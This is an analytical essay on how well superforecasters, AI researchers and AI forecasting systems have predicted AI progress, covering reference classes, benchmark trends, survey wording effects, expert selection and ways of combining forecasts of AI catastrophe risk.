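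Forecasters' expectations of AI's abilities depend on which history they use for comparison. If they compare AI with past technologies, they will expect decades between a working invention and large effects, with a slowdown along the way. If they compare it with earlier benchmarks, they will expect systems to master a new test within a few years of first making progress on it. The best score on MMLU rose from 44% to 86% in two and a half years. On FrontierMath, it rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

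A forecaster can also start from the growth of the inputs to AI progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI figures showing that the computing power used for the largest models grew 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms made it 3 times as effective each year, for a combined improvement of more than tenfold a year. Someone who starts from those figures will not be surprised if the time horizon doubles every few months.

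But forecasters who rely on past scaling trends also have to choose which trends to use. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while the review puts the true rate at 200%. Over four years, the same computing power would become about 3 times as effective at the first rate and 81 times as effective at the second. The superforecasters in the XPT expected an improvement of 20% to 60% a year, on a measure that used image classification, so Cotra's forecast was no better than theirs. People who thought hard about scaling predicted spending better than the superforecasters did, but they also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

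Experience with AI doesn't guarantee that people will use the relevant trend. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's reviewer read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and thought one of the main causes was that they had not extrapolated existing benchmark trends. These respondents wrote about how hard the benchmark seemed but didn't make clear how they got from that to a number.

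The right reference class seems to depend on what the question measures. The history of benchmarks has been a fairly good guide to benchmark scores, and the history of technology has so far been a good guide to AI's effects on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by late 2026, and he reports that there have been none. A forecaster could have been right about both benchmarks and the economy by using a different class for each. But this is easier to see afterwards, and it gives no rule for choosing a class for questions that fall between the two, such as how much research AI will automate.

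Estimates of the risk of human extinction depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests that an average one has less than a 0.01% chance of dying out by 2100. The concerned group in FRI's 2023 debate started instead from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, a class that suggests a far higher risk.

A forecaster can combine the two histories by giving each a weight. Suppose the first implies a risk of 0.01% and the second a risk of 60%. Giving the second a weight of 1% produces a combined risk of about 0.6%, almost all of it from the second history. A weight of 20% produces about 12%. The right weight depends on whether advanced AI would be to humans roughly what humans were to mammoths. The concerned group and the sceptics were arguing about that question, and counting more extinct species won't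 help to answer it.

### The case for caution

It is unfair to judge superforecasters' general habit of caution only on AI, where it failed. Caution helped them on climate technology, where their forecasts were too optimistic but less so than the experts'. If they had concluded from AI that they should trust every confident projection, they would have done worse on hydrogen and carbon capture.

Discounting hype is reasonable too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts about 2025 that people made between 2023 and 2025, and finds that most overestimated how far AI capabilities would advance. It also warns that people who publish striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The collection therefore doesn't represent forecasters in general, though it is a fair sample of what a superforecaster will find when looking for opinions on AI. The superforecaster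 needs to discount such claims, but it is hard to know by how much.

Recently, a fairly small discount on optimistic AI forecasts would have worked. Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, and Todd puts them at 70% to 90% of its pace. But Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

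Several XPT teams justified a larger discount by pointing to 75 years of failed predictions about AI. More systematic evidence doesn't support their argument very well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that their forecasts had been about right overall. The grading was partly subjective, because it is hard to say exactly when AI achieves something. But it suggests that the typical researcher had stopped exaggerating by the time of the XPT, whatever a few famous futurists had said.

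Researchers also did not shift smoothly from too much optimism to too little. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully validated the result. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

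### Bad luck or the wrong method

Todd's list of missed forecasts is the fullest recent collection. These are some of the clearest cases that earlier sections have not covered:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most LEAP panelists) | 5.7% |
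| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd set out to show that almost everyone underestimated AI, so his list may omit forecasts that were too high. He does report his own possible exception, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026. He also claims that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The XPT results fit that claim, but superforecasters and experts gave almost the same answer on the time horizon, and the superforecasters' date for eight-hour software tasks looks better.

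One explanation for the misses is bad luck. Good forecasters give a 5% chance to things that happen 5% of the time, and AI capabilities are so closely related that a single surprise can ruin a long list of forecasts. If forecasters work in 20 unrelated fields, the chance that at least one of them produces a 1-in-20 surprise is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

People would then write a great deal about that field and very little about the other 19. On this view, Todd's list and the four AI questions in the XPT reflect one failure that many people have counted repeatedly.

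The trouble with this explanation is that someone whose forecast was too low in 2022 could start from the new scores in 2025. The earlier surprise gives no reason for the new forecast to be low as well, unless the forecaster keeps making the same mistake. Forecasts made in 2021 for the following year were far too low, and so were the XPT's forecasts from 2022. The forecasts for 2025 in AI Digest's survey were mixed, and the LEAP forecasts that can be checked so far have mostly been too low.

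The forecasts were too low in three of the four periods. If each period were equally likely to go either way, three or more would be low about 31% of the time, so the direction of the errors proves little. Different people also made the forecasts each time. The size of the errors is harder to explain by chance. The first results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and performance on a programming benchmark reached LEAP's median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

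If forecasters underestimated recent AI progress through bad luck, they should expect some of their next errors to be too high and others too low. They should not expect AI to slow down to make up for its recent fast progress, any more than a gambler should expect tails after a run of heads. Someone who predicts a slowdown needs another reason, such as a shortage of money, electricity or data.

The other explanation is that the superforecasters' method fails in AI. In most fields, forecasters do best by finding a base rate and adjusting it slightly, and people who reason from one big idea do badly. But in AI the big idea may have been right, because researchers have found that models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power and data. These regularities are known as scaling laws, and someone who took them seriously in 2021 would have expected more progress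 than the superforecasters did.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a reason understanding might matter more here. Chance settles much of a football match, so even a perfect analyst can't be sure of the result. But whether general AI is within easy reach may depend mostly on existing facts that a clever enough person could work out. The argument helps only people who have that understanding, because for everyone else the answer is as uncertain as if it depended on chance.

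People who reasoned from scaling have a better record than the superforecasters, but not an excellent one. Todd argued in March 2025 that the main sources of progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He counts about three of the numbers he gave with that argument as on track and three or four as too low. Cotra was close on spending but far off on algorithms. They could correctly infer from scaling which direction to adjust their forecasts, but they still needed data to estimate how far.

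Base rates also did better on AI than this explanation suggests. Trend extrapolation is a base-rate method whose reference class is the quantity's own recent past, and individual participants in the XPT failed to beat it on the 38 resolved questions. Forecasters may have chosen too old or too broad a history, or adjusted too far from the trend towards something more familiar. LEAP's medians for the time horizon and Todd's account of his own errors both fit these mistakes better than a general failure of base rates.

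In the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, forecasts were too low on benchmarks but too high on most other measures. A broad habit of anchoring on the present should have made them too low on both, so it fits this evidence badly. The result suggests that the forecasters expected growth in the wrong places rather than no growth, though most of them were not superforecasters.

### AI forecasting systems on AI questions

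AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people on general questions, so it would be useful to know whether they make the same mistake about AI. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question, a negligible difference (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

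Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that the extra software in specialised forecasting systems is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

None of these results separates questions about AI from the rest. The main evidence on AI questions is that, in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If mathematicians confirm the September result, both groups will have missed it, but a single event with a 5% forecast can't show bias. There is good reason to expect AI systems to share the human error, because they learn from what people have written and much of their strength comes from finding and applying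 historical base rates faster than people can.

Language models may also have errors of their own. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events after their training data ended, and found that accuracy varied with the type of question. Recent news improved the models' forecasts in some subjects but worsened them in others, where they put too much weight on rumours or the latest events. On AI questions, a model without recent news would probably start from outdated scores and forecast too low. With the news, its forecasts might shift too far after each announcement, as some people's did after OpenAI announced o3.

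Telling a forecaster to correct for the bias doesn't seem to work. FRI researchers say that when they tell an AI forecaster to assume very fast AI progress, it raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies for each. A person who adds ten points to every forecast about AI would make the same mistake. Both would do better on the XPT's questions about AI benchmarks and worse on questions such as Americans' concern about technology, where the forecasts of AI Digest's respondents were already far too high.

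### How to tell the explanations apart

Organisers could learn more from existing surveys by recording a few mechanical forecasts on the day each survey opens. For a growing quantity, these would assume no change, straight-line growth, the trend over the whole record and the trend over the past year or two, as in the four rows of the time-horizon table. If superforecasters' medians usually fall near the straight line, exponential growth bias is the likely cause. If they follow the long trend, as they did for the time horizon, the problem is the choice of period.

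Comparing forecasts with recent trends in solar power and batteries, which have also grown quickly for years, would show whether superforecasters underestimate fast growth in general or only in AI. If they underestimate only AI, the cause must be something about AI, such as distrust of the people who promote it.

Future errors could also help distinguish bad luck from a faulty method. Suppose forecasts would be too low in 80% of new periods if the method is faulty, and in half if the earlier errors were bad luck. A faulty method would then be about 17 times as likely as bad luck to produce forecasts that are too low in all of the next six periods. But six independent periods could take six years or more, and forecasters will change their methods in the meantime. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025.

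A slowdown in AI would be a misleading test of forecasting skill, because forecasters who always expect less change would finally look accurate, whatever their reasons. Researchers would learn more by checking who had predicted roughly when the slowdown would happen and had named its cause in advance. They could ask now for forecasts of possible causes, including spending on the largest training runs, which the XPT's superforecasters got wrong early enough for others to notice.

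AI forecasting systems might provide an answer sooner. Their developers can give a system only the data available on some past date, ask it to forecast what happened next, then change its instructions and run it again. Researchers could use this to compare base-rate methods with trend extrapolation on hundreds of quantities that once grew quickly, including many that stopped growing. But the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the outcome of a question about 2023. Researchers would have to use older, weaker models, or choose quantities so obscure that the model is unlikely to have learned the result.

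## Domain knowledge against general forecasting skill

Superforecasters may have followed the wrong trends in AI because they knew too little about it. A specialist in 2022 might have seen that spending on training was about to rise steeply, or that models were close to solving a class of problems. If such knowledge matters most, forecasting skill carries over to AI only as far as generalists can acquire that knowledge.

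### What specialists know and generalists can learn

Some benchmark scores barely move for years and then jump, and technical knowledge can help a forecaster tell which scores are about to jump. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems. At 90% it will solve 35%, at 95% it will solve 60%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. A forecaster who follows the accuracy of each step can see steady progress while the overall scores are still low.

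In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as developers made them larger. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to foresee. Specialists may therefore know that a jump is possible without knowing when it will come.

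It would be even more useful to know what companies are about to release. Some OpenAI staff presumably knew o3's score on FrontierMath while AI Digest's first respondents were still forecasting it. But few experts have such knowledge. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts work for leading AI companies, and they may not be free to use what they know.

The main argument for generalists is that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters read up on unfamiliar subjects quickly enough to forecast them well. Many of the facts that forecasters lacked about AI would fit in a short briefing from a specialist. For example, some XPT participants used outdated computing prices, and AI Digest's respondents started from a Cybench score that was ten points too low.

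Understanding is harder to pass on. McCluskey recalls an XPT participant who found it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, the participant could imagine a solution, but McCluskey suspected the participant had similar doubts that they never discussed. Most people have also followed world politics in the news for years, while few in 2022 had followed AI closely enough to have a similar feel for it. But a forecast of extinction from AI is partly about war and how governments respond to danger, and superforecasters have the stronger record on those subjects.

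Specialists may expect too much from their field, even if they know a lot about it, because few people spend a career on a technology they expect to fail. An organiser looking for experts on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, for example, will mostly find people who think it has a future.

### How the two explanations fit the results

On the XPT's four AI questions, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what happened. They may have known more about AI or just expected more from it, and either would have improved their forecasts when progress was fast. The results on climate technology help to separate these explanations. Experts on that subject should have had a better idea of how often new plants open late, yet their forecasts for both hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic and less accurate than those of superforecasters. A tendency to expect more from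 one's own field would explain both sets of results. It would also help explain why the two groups tied overall, because it improves forecasts where technology moves fast and worsens them where it stalls.

That tendency is harder to see in the 2026 results. In LEAP, the two groups' median forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were only six minutes apart, and superforecasters expected general AI three years sooner than experts did. Superforecasters may have learned enough about AI since 2022 to catch up. LEAP's experts are also different people, and more than half are economists or policy researchers, who may be less invested in AI than those who build it.

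If technical knowledge strongly affected forecasts, LEAP's computer scientists should answer differently from its economists, but FRI found only slightly more differences between fields than chance would produce. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about when machines would outperform humans at every task (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a researcher's answer. The region where they had been undergraduates mattered much more, with an average forecast of 30 years for those from Asia and 74 for those from North America. The two groups probably didn't differ enough in their knowledge of AI to explain this gap.

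The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate, most of them superforecasters, studied extinction risk for weeks with help from specialists and hardly changed their estimates. A lack of facts is therefore a poor explanation for low estimates of extinction risk, though it can explain a bad forecast of computing prices.

### The record of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has the longest record of forecasts by AI specialists. It surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys had no group of superforecasters, so they can't show which group forecasts better, but they do show how well technical knowledge works on its own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) warns that its respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

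Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group estimated the same for every occupation. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reaches 50%. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey's newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

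| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A separate survey in 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, also produced a date of 2060 for human-level AI. Researchers' expectations therefore hardly moved for six years, then jumped by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Specialists should have been able to see the progress behind those systems before the public could, so one would expect their forecasts to have changed earlier and more gradually.

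Nobody can score the dates in the table yet, but some of the narrower milestones can be checked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that in late 2022. They expected translation to reach human level by 2024, which looks roughly right. According to a review in Asterisk, their forecasts for the 32 milestones were about right overall.

Researchers' 2023 forecasts for mathematics were much worse. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in about 2045 and to solve a famous open problem in about 2050. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with answers that formal proof checkers verified. According to the blog, it is ambiguous whether AI could also write a publishable paper about such a result unaided. If mathematicians confirm AI's September solution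 to a Millennium Prize problem, the forecast for a famous open problem was more than 20 years too late.

They also seem to have misjudged which tasks were close, which technical knowledge should help with. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove those theorems, but it appears to have managed the theorems first. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. People may see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. But specialists don't always exaggerate how hard their subject is, since the virologists overestimated novices.

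Prominent people in AI have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site is anonymous and picks high-profile predictions, so its success rate doesn't represent experts in general. But it shows how much experts' apparent bias depends on who selects them.

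### How wording changes the answers

The gap in the last column of the table ranges from 56 to 104 years. It should be small or nonexistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including more physical work, or ignored the instruction to consider only what is feasible. Those who answered about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

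Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach fixed levels, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the question about all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

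These effects are much larger than the differences between superforecasters and experts. In LEAP, the two groups' dates for general AI are three years apart, while a change of wording moves AI researchers' answers by more than 50 years. So we can't compare a superforecaster's date from one survey with an expert's date from another.

In the surveys' best-known question, respondents estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this framing. Wording affects the answers, but not enough to explain away researchers' concern. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question.

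In the 2024 survey the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. But Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about other things.

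The 2024 answers are the newest from a large survey, but they predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, suggests that views have changed again. About 22% thought that general AI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. But the poll was small, and it defined general AI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much lower standard than AI Impacts used.

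### Selection among experts

Even a large survey can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The response rate for AI Impacts' survey was 21% in 2016 and 10% in 2024. In 2016 Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject, so that people with strong views would have less reason to respond. Those who answered were similar to those who didn't in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but none of these characteristics shows how worried someone is about AI. Portfolio says the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

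Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median answer to a version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before the event began. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The audience answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

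In the XPT, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. To estimate the most this difference could explain, suppose every attender gave a higher estimate of extinction risk than every non-attender, and non-attenders in both groups had the same distribution of views. Of every 100 experts, 58 are non-attenders, so the median expert would be at about the 86th percentile of non-attenders (50/58). The median superforecaster would be at about the 55th (50/91). Estimates of extinction risk from AI varied by factors of thousands, so the difference between these two percentiles could easily account for the eightfold gap between the groups' medians.

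The true effect is probably smaller, because some attendees will have given low estimates and some non-attendees high ones. The 42% also covers experts from all the tournament's fields, and the share among AI experts may differ. Attendance may also result from someone's views. A researcher who concludes that AI is dangerous has a good reason to visit a group that discusses the danger, so excluding attendees would remove such researchers because of their conclusion.

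How two groups were selected can explain why they disagree, but not which of them is right. If meetup attenders expected faster AI progress than other experts did, including them made the experts' benchmark forecasts more accurate, whatever had drawn them to the subject. Superforecasters were also selected. They earned their title on questions about a world that mostly changes slowly, which may have favoured people who expect slow change to continue.

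FRI could compare how accurately experts who had attended meetups and experts who had not answered the resolved AI questions. If the two groups were equally accurate, the experts' lead over superforecasters would be more likely to reflect knowledge that both groups of experts had.

### Forecasters with both kinds of skill

Some people combine technical knowledge with forecasting experience. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's survey for 2025. If all respondents had been equally skilled, the chance of three people named in advance all finishing in the top 41 would have been about one in a thousand.

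That is good evidence of skill at forecasting AI one year ahead, but the three were not a random sample. They volunteered, agreed to share their names and forecast AI for a living. Eli Lifland, who helped organise the survey, also co-wrote the project's updates on AI timelines, so a colleague may have helped choose the questions. The survey covered only one year and a few related indicators. Their record over longer periods is less impressive, since events have so far moved more slowly than in the project's scenario *AI 2027*.

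Planned Obsolescence, whose author also studies AI closely, was too cautious instead. In January 2026 its author chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By mid-August, AI was well ahead of these forecasts in mathematics, slightly ahead in playing and designing games, and about on schedule in video and logistics. Two AI models did much of the grading. The author estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

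Other people with both skills have had mixed results. The forecasting group Samotsvety badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, while Steinhardt forecast well after one poor year. Only a handful of such people have published forecasts that anyone has scored, and most of them selected themselves. FRI could test whether the combination helps by asking LEAP's roughly 60 superforecasters about their technical background and comparing those with and without one.

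### Combining the two groups' forecasts

Someone who has one probability from superforecasters and another from experts may need a single number. A common method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and taking the logarithm makes each doubling of the odds an equal step. If w is the weight on the experts, the combined forecast is:

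Combined log-odds = w × ln(experts' odds) + (1 − w) × ln(superforecasters' odds)

In the XPT, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. The equal-weight average of these forecasts depends on the method. Averaging their log-odds (−5.57 and −3.48) gives −4.52, or a probability of 1.07%, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 1.69%.

The next table applies the formula to three questions from earlier sections. The first is from METR's 2025 survey and the other two are from the XPT.

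| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | 20% weight on experts | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes three times as fast before 2029 | 8% | 20% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.58% | 1.07% | 1.99% |

Raising the weight from 20% to 80% multiplies the estimate by 1.7 for faster AI progress and by 3.5 for extinction. The effect is larger for extinction because the groups' forecasts are further apart.

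One way to weight experts against superforecasters is to use the weights that would have worked best on past questions. The experts would get all the weight based on the XPT's four AI questions and none based on the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, while the tie across all 38 questions suggests roughly equal weights. The choice depends on which past questions are most like the new one, and none is a close match for extinction.

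The two weights do not have to add up to one, either. If the groups had reached their low estimates from separate evidence, each estimate would support the other, and the combined forecast should move further from 50%, as it did in the Good Judgment Project's winning method. Multiplying the equally weighted log-odds for extinction by 1.5 lowers the combined forecast from 1.07% to 0.11%, below either group's own estimate. An adjustment that large would be hard to justify because the XPT's superforecasters and experts had spent months reading the same arguments, though nobody has measured how much their evidence overlapped.
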